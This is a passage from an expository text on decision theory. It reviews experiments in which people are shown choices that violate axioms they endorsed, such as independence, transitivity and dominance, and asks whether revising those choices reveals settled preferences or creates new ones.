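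The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had picked, the experimenters showed them the rule and the choices side by side. The subjects could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict as it was. Any of their decisions, original or revised, could determine what they earned.

People who had picked an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't picked it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows what people did about violations of axioms they had picked. The rows don't all add up to 100% because some people changed both the axiom and their choices, or made new choices that still violated the axiom.

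| Axiom | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction property | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Same choice from the same pair every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

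Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, because people changed their choices much more often than they dropped the axiom. But they warn against generalising from lotteries that they selected to produce violations.

The results for dominance suggest that leaving a conflict unresolved does not necessarily mean that a person has considered the axiom and rejected it. Dominance requires a person to choose a lottery if it gives them a better chance of winning more than any given amount. It was the most popular of the six axioms, and hardly anyone would defend choosing the worse lottery, yet people left half of these conflicts unresolved. Confusion or fatigue is a more plausible explanation. The same explanation could apply to independence, which also involves mixtures of lotteries.

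Branch independence is the axiom most relevant to Allais. It requires that if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part with the same thing in both doesn't reverse the preference between them. In Allais's choices, the shared part is an 89% chance of $500,000, which he replaces with an 89% chance of nothing. The experiment tested this axiom with only one problem, which produced 22 violations. Nobody simply dropped the axiom, but this is too little evidence to decide between Savage and Allais.

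### What the reanalysis and replication found

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data with methods that account for repeated answers from the same person. They confirmed that people prefer the axioms to the controls. But when they compared how often people changed their choices to fit an axiom and to fit its control, they found a clear difference only for transitivity and the contraction property.

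Some people may change their choices to fit any rule an experimenter shows them. In an online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that when participants' choices broke the independence axiom, they changed them to fit it in 31% of cases. Participants who had picked the opposite rule but made choices that broke it changed those choices just as often. We therefore can't treat all the changes in favour of independence as evidence that people consider it rational.

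Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, using an analysis plan registered in advance. They tested only the contraction property, which had done well in the original study. The axiom was picked by 78% of people and its opposite by 51%, so at least 29% picked both, although the two rules contradict each other. People whose choices broke the axiom changed them to correct 21% of the violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The axiom has some appeal beyond a willingness to follow rules, but even in this favourable case people left most of their violations uncorrected or dropped the axiom.

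From these results and the earlier experiments on Allais's choices, Bayle and colleagues conclude that people who violate independence are better understood as rejecting it. They also suggest that independence may be so complicated that people fail to recognise their violations. Someone who rejects the axiom should drop it when shown the conflict, but subjects did so in only 16% of cases in the laboratory and 24% online. They more often did nothing, which fits better with a failure to recognise the violation.

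More reflective people don't clearly favour independence either. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the axiom in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. If Allais's experimental definition were applied with more weight on the second group, independence would lose some support. However, such tests measure how well people resist a tempting wrong answer to a puzzle, not how well they judge an axiom.

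*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes experiments that ask people to endorse an abstract axiom before they choose from those that give people arguments about choices they have already made. It counts only a handful of such studies since Gilboa proposed his test. The difference in approach may explain some of the disagreement. People can endorse a rule about coloured circles without considering what it implies for a guaranteed fortune, whereas Savage's argument addresses that case directly. But people who endorse the rule first are responding to their own earlier judgement when they revise, not to an expert's advice.

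### When there was no preference to correct

Someone who changes their mind may have had no settled preference until the experimenter asked, so the change alone doesn't show that they have discovered what they really preferred. Of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects who wanted to always choose the same way from the same pair of lotteries, 46% failed to do so at least once in a session of about an hour. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule were the ones that had "troubled" them most. Someone without a settled preference can use an axiom to make up their mind.

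Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) raise a more general doubt about latent preferences. Economists who try to recover these preferences assume that each person has some way of reasoning that would produce consistent preferences if psychological mechanisms didn't interfere, but they rarely explain what this reasoning is or why its results should be consistent. As with Logan's preferences among authors, we can't tell from a circle of choices which one was the error, and perhaps none of them was. The person might respond to different features in each comparison and have no underlying ranking.

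Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, are more optimistic. They think that people's first choices between risky options may contain mistakes, and that their reconsidered choices are a better guide to what matters for their welfare. They asked 596 Cornell University students about hypothetical retirement investments, describing the same decisions in different ways. They then pointed out conflicting choices and let the students reconsider. The revised choices were on average more consistent with almost all the axioms tested.

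The students never saw the axioms, which removes one source of pressure. But an experimenter who points out that two answers conflict still suggests that the answers should agree. We would also expect greater consistency whether the students were uncovering preferences they already had or forming new ones.

We could distinguish these explanations by varying the order in which we ask people about their choices. We could ask some people first whether they would accept an even chance of halving or doubling their wealth, and then show them what their answer implies for the ten-toss game. We could ask others about the ten-toss game first and work back to the single gamble. If both groups had settled preferences and the questions only helped to reveal them, their final stakes should be about the same on average. If the first group staked 20% and the second 10%, the order of the questions would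 have helped to create the preferences, and we could not infer people's original utility function from either stake.
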